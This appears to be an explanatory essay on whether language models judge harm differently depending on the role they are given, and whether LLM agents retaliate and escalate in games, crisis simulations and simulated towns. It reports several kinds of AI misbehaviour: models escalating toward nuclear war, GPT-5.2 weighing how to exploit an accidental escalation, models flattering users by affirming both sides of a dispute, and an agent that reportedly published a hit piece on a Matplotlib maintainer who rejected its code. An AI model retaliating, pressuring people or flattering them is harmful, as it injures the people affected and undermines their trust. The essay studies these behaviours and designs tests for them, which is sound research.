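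The counts can't rule out spirals in particular quarrels, since an average rate below 1 may include a few pairs with rates above 1. Some long feuds would happen even without such pairs. If 45% of killings lead to exactly one in return, about one new quarrel in 50 will produce at least five acts of revenge. People are more likely to remember that one than the 27 or so that end with the first death.

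## Do language models judge harm by the role they are given?

People ask language models who was in the wrong in a quarrel, so it matters whether the answer depends on who is asking. Researchers can test this by swapping the roles.

### Three ways a model could acquire the gap

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. Much of what people write about harm comes from one of the parties. Victims and perpetrators describe harm differently, so a model that predicts text well will learn to link the speaker's role to how the harm is described. If it continued Tom's story, it would probably mention his sister's present and the earlier incidents, whereas in Ana's it would probably mention her call.

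Developers then adjust the model using ratings from people who compare its answers. Raters may prefer answers that sound kind or take their side. This could teach a model to favour whoever is asking, whether that person caused the harm or suffered it. It could also teach a model to avoid accusing anyone, which would make it more charitable than the text it learned from.

The prompt can also create the gap. If a developer tells a model that it is the agent that did a task, or the reviewer who checks the work, the model writes what somebody in that position might write.

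The three routes lead to different predictions. A gap that comes from the text should exist before developers adjust the model. A gap that comes from ratings should match the user's side, whether he is the perpetrator or the victim. A gap that comes from the prompt should disappear when the prompt assigns no role. The routes can also work together, since a prompt can only make a model write like a victim if the model has learned how victims write.

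### What a role swap measures

Swapping the model's role between victim and perpetrator keeps the event the same, so a difference between the two ratings should come from the role. A version with no role shows how much each role contributes. If a model rates a harm 5 with no role, 6 as the victim and 3 as the perpetrator, the victim role raised the rating by 1 and the perpetrator role lowered it by 2. Both changes are measured from the model's own neutral rating, which could itself be wrong.

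Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so they can give different answers to the same question. A researcher has to compare the change after a role swap with the change after repeating the same prompt. The two prompts also need to contain the same facts. If only Tom's version mentions the earlier incidents, a harsher verdict on Ana may be a reasonable response to the extra information.

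### The same dispute in another voice

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. One model rewrote each dispute in several ways. Four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5) then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was to blame. Surface edits, such as an added remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. When the models judged an unedited post again, their verdicts changed in 4% to 13% of cases, so the surface edits probably made no real difference. Retelling the dispute from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

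In the retellings, the models blamed one party alone less often and blamed both or neither more often. Many of the changed verdicts did not affect whether the narrator was at fault. In the 3,106 that did, the models newly blamed the narrator in 1,852 and cleared him in 1,254, so they judged narrators somewhat more favorably in the original posts than in the retellings.

These results don't establish that the models sided with whoever wrote "I". The third-person retelling changed 27.3% of verdicts, but the other retelling changed 21.3% while keeping the first person. It only removed the forum's slang and ended with a plain question about fault. The models also received different instructions and answer labels with each version. In the same study, moving the instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, even though the text of the dispute stayed the same. The effect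 of voice alone could therefore be small. No version included the other party's side of the story.

The study's smaller additions are more directly relevant to how victims write. Of three additions meant to shift blame onto the other party, the most effective was the narrator's remark that the other person had done this kind of thing before. Tom's account contains such a remark, and a model could reasonably treat it as evidence. When the narrator instead insisted that he had done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator rose by 1.9 percentage points.

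*Synthetic Socratic Debates* came closer to a role swap by telling models to imagine being one of the parties. The researchers chose 131 relationship disputes that had evenly divided human judges. The models scored each dispute from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the other party is to blame).

| Position in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
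| Narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted blame to the other side in each position, and their scores in the two positions were about 1.5 points apart. Compared with no role, GPT-4o's score moved more as the opponent (0.90) than as the narrator (0.58), while Llama's moved more as the narrator (1.12) than as the opponent (0.43). Reversing the order of the two options also moved Llama's score by 0.34, so its shift as the opponent is only slightly larger than an effect of option order.

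Asking a model to imagine being someone partly asks it to argue that person's case, so these scores may show only that the models followed the instruction. People who imagine a role don't always argue for the person in it, as Frisch's experiments with the child beside the bath showed.

### Agents that do the work and agents that check it

Developers often put several agents (models that carry out tasks) in a team, where one does the work and another reviews it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether agents share a habit psychologists have described in people, who tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on personal faults. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks, each with two plausible causes. For example, a program might run out of time because the server was slow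 or because the agent had chosen bad settings. Each model read every record twice, once as the agent that had done the task and once as an outside auditor, and each time had to blame either the agent or something external.

Half of the records described one agent working for another. In 23 of these 100 cases, GPT-5.1 blamed circumstances when given the actor's role but blamed the agent when given the auditor's role. It did the reverse in 3 cases. Overall, it blamed circumstances in 55 cases as the actor and in 35 as the auditor. Random inconsistency would have produced changes in both directions about equally often. All six models leaned the same way, and together they made 154 changes that excused the actor and 33 that did the opposite.

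The other half described an agent working for a person. Here GPT-5.1 excused itself only 5 times, because it blamed the agent from both positions in 94 of the 100 cases. GPT-5 excused itself 22 times and the much smaller Qwen3-4B 29 times. Li and colleagues think GPT-5.1's readiness to blame the agent deserves further study. User ratings are one possible cause, since people are unlikely to rate an assistant highly if it blames them.

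The experiment compared a perpetrator with a witness, since the auditor had not suffered from the failure. No model judged the failure in the role of the user whose work had gone wrong. Li and colleagues also made the records ambiguous on purpose, so it is impossible to say which answers were mistaken.

They addressed that problem by using questions whose failures had a known cause. One stage of a system searched for documents, and an agent answered from them. A wrong answer was the agent's fault if the search had found the necessary document; otherwise the cause lay outside the agent. Three models judged the failures as a defensive worker and as a critical observer. On financial questions, the cause they named changed with the role in 18% to 53% of cases. They identified the right cause only 43% to 55% of the time.

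Li's team then trained a small model to write down its first reaction, argue against it and settle on a cause, and rewarded it for correct answers. On the same questions, its answer changed with its assigned role in 12% of cases, and it identified the right cause in 71%. Training can therefore weaken the effect of a role. However, the prompts explicitly asked for defensiveness, so they probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary job description. According to Li and colleagues, simply telling an agent to be objective usually makes it justify itself.

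Calling something a model's own work may be enough to change how the model treats it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to its earlier answer when it could see it, but not when the researchers said the answer came from another model of similar size. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models judged identical outputs differently depending on whether they or someone else had produced them, and that the difference was larger than in people. Neither study involved harm to anyone.

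### A weaker bias than people's

Language model agents were less self-serving than people in a task where two partners shared every gain and loss. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 Llama-3.3-70B agents a game that 764 people had already played. Each partner chose one of nine places to look for food, and places with more food also had a higher risk of a predator attack. The pair then went to the point midway between their choices. Afterward, each partner said how much of the credit for a success, or the blame for an attack, was their own.

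On a scale from 0 to 1, people claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures, while the agents claimed 0.031 more. People who had chosen a riskier place than their partner also took more of the responsibility, especially after an attack. Agents did the same, but the link between risk and responsibility was weaker after an attack than after a success.

If models simply copied this bias from human writing, the two figures should have been closer. But the comparison rests on one model, and the researchers had given its agents cautious, neutral or bold personalities. Both partners also lost the same amount in an attack, so neither was purely a perpetrator or a victim. The agents' bias did not predict how much they compromised with their partner once the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners' choices, so an agent's judgments may not predict its behavior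 well.

### Motives and malice

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found a tendency opposite to hostile attribution bias, although a model that had learned from human stories might also be expected to show that bias. Their scenario was about whistleblowing, not provocation. An employee of an insurance company learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice, and he either keeps quiet or reports it to the company, the regulator or a newspaper.

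In an earlier study, 201 people read the story and explained in their own words why he acted as he did. Depending on the version, 8.5% to 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B complete a sentence about his motive 100 times for each version, and 0% to 1% of its answers mentioned such a wish.

When the researchers added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge against his colleagues, the model named malice in 55% to 93% of its answers. A sentence of similar length about moving an armchair left the figure at 0% to 7%. The model could therefore name malice, but it rarely did unless the story included a reason for it.

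The model's ratings were also charitable. In a similar story, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. On a six-point scale, the model rated the doctor's wish to harm his colleague 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. When the doctor reported the fraud, four recent Claude models also rated this wish lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points.

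Wu and Shi tested whether training on raters' feedback had taught the model to hide its suspicions. They used probes, simple statistical tools that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents a given motive. The probe readings for ill will were about as low as the model's ratings, so there was no sign of hidden suspicion. For duty and concern for others as the doctor's motives, the model's ratings were clearly higher than the probe readings. That gap would be expected if raters had preferred generous answers, though other causes are possible.

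This charity toward whistleblowers may not extend to a colleague who breaks a mug. A whistleblower has an obvious good reason to act, and the people he harms have done something wrong. Even if the charity does extend to ordinary quarrels, it may not last, because every harm after the first is done by someone with a grudge. It is unclear whether the model would then become more suspicious than people, since the human figures come from the version of the story without the grudge.

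### Who was harmed

Models' verdicts also depend on who suffers the harm. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 conflicts from the same Reddit forum and produced four versions of each, covering every combination of male and female narrator and other party. Depending on the model, making the narrator a woman reduced the odds that the model would blame the narrator by 9% to 52%, while making the other party a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

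In one conflict, the narrator refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to be worth the cost. Three of the four models blamed a male narrator when the partner was his girlfriend but not when the partner was his boyfriend.

The overall change was smaller than those odds might suggest. The models seldom blamed narrators to begin with, and changing someone's gender altered only 5% to 19% of verdicts. Some of those changes went against women, and the net shift in their favour was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues explored why verdicts changed, they found that the other party's gender could affect how harmed, reasonable or sympathetic that person seemed, though the pattern differed between models.

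A bias of this kind would be unfair, but would not by itself make retaliation grow. Suppose Ana and Tom both rely on a model that counts harm to Ana at 1.2 times its actual size and harm to Tom correctly. If Ana does Tom 12 units of harm, he can match it by doing her 10, which the model counts as 12. She can then match that by doing him 12 again. Tom suffers more harm than Ana, but the harms don't grow. A bias towards whoever is currently the victim would increase the harm at every step.

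Models also rate victims as better people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* used a story about a student who lends a classmate her iPad. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. The breakage is not evidence about the owner's character, but five models rated her trustworthiness and morality 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad was broken. The comparable figure for people is 0.5. Each model gave only ten answers per version of this one story, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

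### Advice to one side

People who ask a model for advice about a quarrel usually give it only their own side. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* also tested models on some of the posts without instructions, so that the models could reply as they would to an ordinary user. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. When the verdict on whether the narrator was at fault changed, it changed in the narrator's favor 775 times and against the narrator 100 times. About a fifth of the replies to unedited posts gave no verdict, and the models generally tended to offer sympathy and practical suggestions.

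Another model sorted these replies into verdicts. Its verdicts matched those of human raters exactly only about half the time, but they matched much more often on whether the narrator was at fault.

The paper also cites work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who gave models opposing accounts of the same conflicts. In nearly half of the cases, the models affirmed both, as one would expect if training had taught them to side with the user. If Ana and Tom each described the mug to such a model, it might tell both of them that they were right. Each would then return to the quarrel more certain, even if the model had no stable estimate of how much harm either had done.

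However, tests of flattery may partly measure politeness. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, point out that many of these tests count things like validation and positive wording, which people also use when they disagree politely. The researchers took comments telling Reddit users that they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to show more understanding. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for flattery.

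Isley's team also asked 200 people to compare original replies with more understanding versions that gave the same verdict. Participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and expected users to be more likely to listen to them. For replies that models had written, the gain in quality was only 0.13 points. Participants were predicting how other people would react, so the results don't show that anyone in a real quarrel would apologise more readily. A model can tell Tom that it understands why the mug mattered without telling him he was right to withhold the message.

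### When a model hears an accusation

If both parties agree to let a model decide, it has to read what each says about the other. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested something similar with a simulated supply chain of six agents. Each agent reported on its own step, and a separate model read the reports and named the step where a fault had entered.

Arslan expected that telling the agents they shared responsibility would make them less likely to report faults, as it can with people, and that the effect would grow when more companies were involved. The data did not support this.

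The auditing model had a different weakness, in that it often repeated the agents' false alarms. In chains with no fault, it never blamed an agent if none had reported a problem. If any agent had, it blamed one in 34.4% or 62.6% of cases, depending on which model ran the chain. In one set of chains, when no agent had named the true source of a fault, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases when given the agents' reports and in 60.3% when given the original documents.

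Arslan then deleted the line where each agent named a suspect. In those same cases, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. But where an agent had suspected the right step, deleting the line cut accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. An accusation is therefore useful if the accuser is usually right. In a quarrel, where each side has a reason to blame the other, it may be safer to show a model the messages and dates before either side's interpretation of them.

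### Blame and the size of the harm

Nearly all of these experiments measured blame, cause or motive. A model that assigns Ana more blame when it speaks for Tom has not estimated how much the breakage hurt him.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What the model judged |
|---|---|---|
| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* | How the dispute was told | Who was at fault |
| *Synthetic Socratic Debates* | Which party the model imagined being | Who was at fault |
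| Li and colleagues | Actor or auditor | The cause of a failure |
| Okada and colleagues | Success or failure | Its share of credit or blame |
| Wu and Shi | How the whistleblower acted, and whether he had a grudge | His motive |
| Sharma and colleagues | The gender of each party | Who was at fault, and in some probes how harmed the other party seemed |
| *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* | Whether a harm had happened | The victim's character |

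Sharma's probes come closest to measuring the size of a harm, but they varied the victim's gender, not the model's role. Measuring harm separately from fault matters because perpetrators and victims disagree more reliably about fault than about harm, and the same could be true of models.

A direct test would give a model the same facts about one harm three times: as the perpetrator, as the victim and with no role. Each time the model would estimate the harm, preferably in money, because an escalation ratio requires amounts rather than points on a scale. Suppose it sets fair compensation for the mug at €30 with no role, €36 as Tom, the victim, and €24 as Ana, the perpetrator. Its estimates would then be 1.2 times the neutral value as the victim and 0.8 times as the perpetrator. Someone who used those estimates to return equal harm would return 1.5 times what he had received.

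The researcher would have to repeat each prompt to measure how much the model's answers vary, and keep the instructions and answer format identical in all three versions. She could include some losses with a known price, such as a phone with a receipt, to check the neutral estimate. Running the test on the same model before and after its developers adjusted it with ratings would show whether the ratings created, widened or reduced the gap.

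## Do language-model agents escalate when they are wronged?

A model that rates a harm as larger when it speaks for the victim won't necessarily escalate when it acts as an agent. The bias would cause escalation only if the agent tried to match the harm it suffered. An agent trained to let harms pass has an escalation ratio of zero, however biased its estimates are. An agent with unbiased estimates might still hit back twice as hard because it was instructed to win.

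To tell retaliation from unprovoked harm, a researcher needs to know how much damage the agent does when nobody has harmed it. If it does 3 units of damage to a peaceful neighbour and 8 to one that has just done 5 units of damage to it, only 5 of the 8 are a response to the harm. The ratio of damage returned to damage received is 1.6 if all 8 units are counted, but 1 if only the retaliation is counted.

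### One defection, nine in return

Most studies of agents use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which every defection is the same size, so an agent can escalate only by defecting more often than its opponent did. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a scripted player that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. The result held when the team reordered or renamed the options and replaced points with dollars or coins.

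GPT-4's defections may not have been retaliation, though. When GPT-4 was told in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, including the first, before anyone had harmed it. Exploiting a player who never punishes earns more points, and defecting is also the standard solution when both players know how many rounds there will be. As in Keysar's taking game, either greed or grievance could lead to the same moves.

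The team then told GPT-4 only that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and the model began cooperating again in round 3. An innocent explanation for the first defection was apparently enough, much as it was for the boys who heard that their puzzle had been wrecked by accident.

Akata and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This improved its play in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to end up at the same place but prefer different ones. Since that game involves no harm to avenge, the improvement doesn't show that prediction would make an agent more forgiving.

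### How often models forgive

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with the payoffs from the earlier example of Ana and Tom (5, 3, 1 and 0). They recorded how often each model cooperated in the round after it cooperated and its opponent defected. In the three tournaments below, each round had a 10% chance of being the last.

| Model | Against scripted players | With a random player added back in each phase | Against other models, a Bayesian program and a random player |
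|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 23.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Did not play | Did not play | 62.6% |

Tit-for-tat would score 0% throughout. With these payoffs and a 10% chance that the game ends, a player can forgive about a quarter of defections before a partner gains by defecting once and then cooperating again. Claude forgave far more than that, yet the number of Claude players grew from four to five, while the number of GPT-4o mini players fell from four to three. Claude's leniency did it little harm, perhaps because all three language models cooperated in more than 90% of their moves.

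GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often in one tournament as in another, so no single figure describes how vengeful a model is. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, for models as well as people, though that claim describes Gemini better than Claude.

These agents weren't especially hostile overall. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites several recent papers that found that language models cooperate much more than people do in a range of such games.

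### When moves come out wrong

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested how errors affect newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. Instead of choosing individual moves, each model wrote complete strategies meant to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, then turned them into computer programs. Twelve players, four of each kind, competed in a simulated population in which successful kinds spread until only one was left.

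Without errors, aggressive players seldom took over. When the simulation reversed 10% of moves at random, they took over more often for every model and prompt style. With the plainest prompt, their share of the wins rose from 2% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 14% for GPT-5.4 Mini. With errors, they won between 14% and 40% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance, so errors mostly removed the cooperators' advantage.

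This finding is about the strategies that models write. The prompt, not a grievance, determined which players were aggressive, and a program cannot take offence during a game. Errors did the most damage when aggressive players already made up two thirds of the population. In that case, the aggressive players took over in 52% to 77% of runs and the cooperators in no more than 25%.

### Replies that can vary in size

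Few studies let an agent decide how much harm to return. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment. The agents ran on Qwen 2.5 models of various sizes. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the amount it dealt out in the next (correlations between −0.13 and +0.12). Fehl's students, by contrast, retaliated more harshly when they had been harmed more.

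That seems to be weak evidence against matching, because the agents saw the others' contributions without names. An agent would have had trouble retaliating against the right target.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* comes closer to a matching test. In this 2026 experiment, two agents each chose a number, as two firms might choose how much to produce, and a higher number could raise an agent's profit at the other's expense. In round 6, the researchers forced one agent's number up to 5.625, and the other agent responded with 5.0. In round 7, they lowered the first agent's number to 2.5, and the other agent lowered its own to 3.75.

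If 3.75 is the cooperative level, the betrayal exceeded it by 1.875 and the agent's reply by 1.25, an escalation ratio of about 0.67. That ratio may overstate the retaliation, because under the profit formula an agent facing 5.625 would earn the most by choosing about 4.69. Self-interest therefore explains three quarters of the agent's increase, and only the last 0.31 reduced its own profit. This was one staged betrayal with one reply before the other side backed down, so it can't show what two such agents would do over a longer quarrel.

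### Climbing a ladder

Crisis simulations let agents choose from a much wider range of harms. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. Some simulations began with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with neither. All the models escalated early on, whatever the starting point, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

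The neutral start gave the nations no attack to answer, so some of the escalation was unprovoked, at least at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), and the nuclear strikes were rare. The same paper reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and that better reasoning didn't reduce it.

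In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The mildest action a model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

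These figures are consistent with agents answering harm with greater harm, but they can't establish it. Both sides moved at the same time, so an escalation in turn 7 might be a reply to turn 6 or part of a plan already under way. To interpret the 25%, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions. We can't calculate an escalation ratio from the ladder, because its numbers rank actions but don't measure their damage. For example, a strategic threat, which kills nobody by itself, scores 850, while the first use of tactical weapons scores 450.

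Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than anything its opponents had just done. In games with no time limit, its highest action was typically a nuclear alert, and it won none of the four games it played against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it was typically prepared to threaten a strategic nuclear strike, and it won 75% of them. In one game with a deadline, it acted with restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign in the 19th, when it was about to lose. It had suffered losses, but their size doesn't explain why it escalated on that turn.

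The simulation occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one and told only that side. Some models considered exploiting the accident instead of showing remorse. After one of its own actions was replaced, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and that this gave it an opportunity.

The models had to forecast the opponent's move every turn, and they still escalated. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its opponents showed, and Gemini tended to expect less. But every game included forecasts, so it's possible that the models would have escalated even more without them.

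### Simulated towns

In longer simulations, agents can harm each other in many ways without being asked to. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation, built by the researchers' own company, in which agents lived in five virtual towns for 15 days. The agents could vote, exchange messages, and punch or intimidate one another, and they kept records of their relationships. The towns had the same roles and rules but ran on different models.

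In the town that ran on Grok 4.1 Fast, agents punched, intimidated and stole from each other in chains of reprisal. In another episode, an agent running on Claude responded to repeated arson with a single act of intimidation. The researchers ran only one town per model, so the contrast may be partly due to chance. Agents on the same model also behaved differently in the town that mixed several models, which suggests that retaliation depends partly on the other agents in the town.

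As with Tom's phone message, a theft and a punch can't be measured on a common scale, so we can't tell from the chains whether the quarrels escalated.

In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), one agent, whose prompt emphasised its own survival and reproduction, attacked another of the same type without provocation and took 6 of the victim's 20 health points. In its reasoning, the attacker called the victim a dangerous competitor. It kept attacking for several rounds, while the victim spent its turns trying to arrange joint hunts with a group that ignored it. The victim died without hitting back, so the mounting damage did not come from retaliation.

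### The agent whose code was rejected

The best-known case outside a simulation involves Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In 2026 he closed a proposed code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which presented itself as an AI agent. Mossdorf writes in *WTF* that the account's blog published an attack on Shambaugh within about a day. The Decoder reports that the agent had researched his background first.

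The post is a victim's account of the kind Baumeister collected. In the passage reproduced in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the writer insists that nothing was wrong with the code and that Shambaugh rejected it because he didn't want contributions from AI agents. The writer also accuses him of gatekeeping. In his own account, reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh says the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the change.

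Most people would probably consider a public attack on a named volunteer worse than a rejected code contribution. If so, the escalation ratio was above 1. But the case includes only one reply, and the first act was an ordinary decision that harmed the agent only in the sense of stopping it from completing its task. If the agent was trying to get the code accepted, it was applying pressure rather than repaying a loss.

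It is also unclear how much of this the agent did by itself. Shambaugh says it acted autonomously but that he didn't know who owned it, and the owner could have suggested the post or written it. 404 Media calls it an "alleged" agent and notes that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of human activity passed off as AI behaviour. Selection bias is also a problem, because agents that accept a rejection don't make the news.

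### Prompts, memory and age

The instructions may have produced much of this behaviour. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that the wording of a prompt heavily influences play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) suggests punishment to agents by asking them to decide whether it is a worthwhile way to enforce cooperation. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026) reports that researchers could reliably reproduce the reactive aggression seen in some children by giving agents suitable profiles.

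Payne's scenarios raise the same doubt. Some told the models that backing down could lose them their allies, or that an opportunity might not come again. The scenarios also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. A model that refuses every concession under those conditions may be doing what the scenario prompts it to do. This limits what the experiment shows about a model's general tendencies, but deployed agents could behave the same way, because the people who deploy them also write prompts about winning and deadlines.

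Models' training data also includes descriptions of these games. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization can't explain their results, since they varied how likely each game was to end, added random players and paired models with one another, which the older literature never did. I don't find this fully convincing. When the chance of ending rose to 75% a round, Gemini cooperated only 2.2% of the time, and defecting is the textbook strategy for a game that will probably last one round. GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7% of the time under the same conditions, so the two models at least weren't reproducing the same memorized strategy.

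Teo found signs of memory in how his models responded to the length of the game. They cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but didn't defect in the last round when they knew it was the last. He concludes that they recognised the type of game without working out what to do at each step. Such an agent might know that tit-for-tat is a good strategy and still fail to keep track of what each player has done to the other.

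The results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4 forgave nothing in Akata's game, while GPT-4o mini, a later model from the same company, forgave nearly half of all defections in one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. The games differed, so the change may not be due to the model. Some patterns do seem to last. Payne saw strong parallels between his three models and their predecessors in the earlier tournaments, and Zúñiga Bolívar found that a model's developer was a better predictor of the outcome than its generation.

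### A matching test for agents

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a researcher tells an agent to return exactly the harm it received and measures what it returns. In one possible design, two agents would each have tasks to finish, and each could slow the other down. The researcher would have the first agent delay the second by 0, 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and the second could respond by deleting some of the first agent's finished work. The researcher would know how many minutes each deletion sets the first agent back, but the agents would see only what happened, not the minutes, so neither could copy a number.

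Suppose the second agent causes a loss of 2 minutes when nobody has harmed it, and losses of 8, 14 and 26 minutes after the three delays. In the earlier formula for replies, *y* = *a* + *b* × *x*, this gives *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.2. The agent causes 2 minutes of loss unprovoked, plus 1.2 minutes for each minute it has lost. Two such agents would escalate without limit, whereas two with the same *a* and a *b* of 0.6 would settle at 5 minutes per reply.

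She would run the test with an instruction to match and again with no instruction about retaliation, to see whether an agent that can't match accurately would choose to retaliate at all. Separately, she would ask the same model to estimate each loss as the perpetrator and as the victim. If the estimates imply a ratio of 1.5 and the agent instructed to match returns 1.5 times what it suffered, the bias in its judgment has probably carried over into its retaliation. If it returns an equal amount, something has corrected the bias between the judgment and the act.

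Then she would let two agents play each other live for a dozen turns, with some of the delays accidental. She might also let them apologise, as in *From Apology to Action* (2026), where each agent sees whether the other has apologised before it chooses its next move. The test needs no human participants, so she could repeat it with different prompts and whenever a developer replaces the model.
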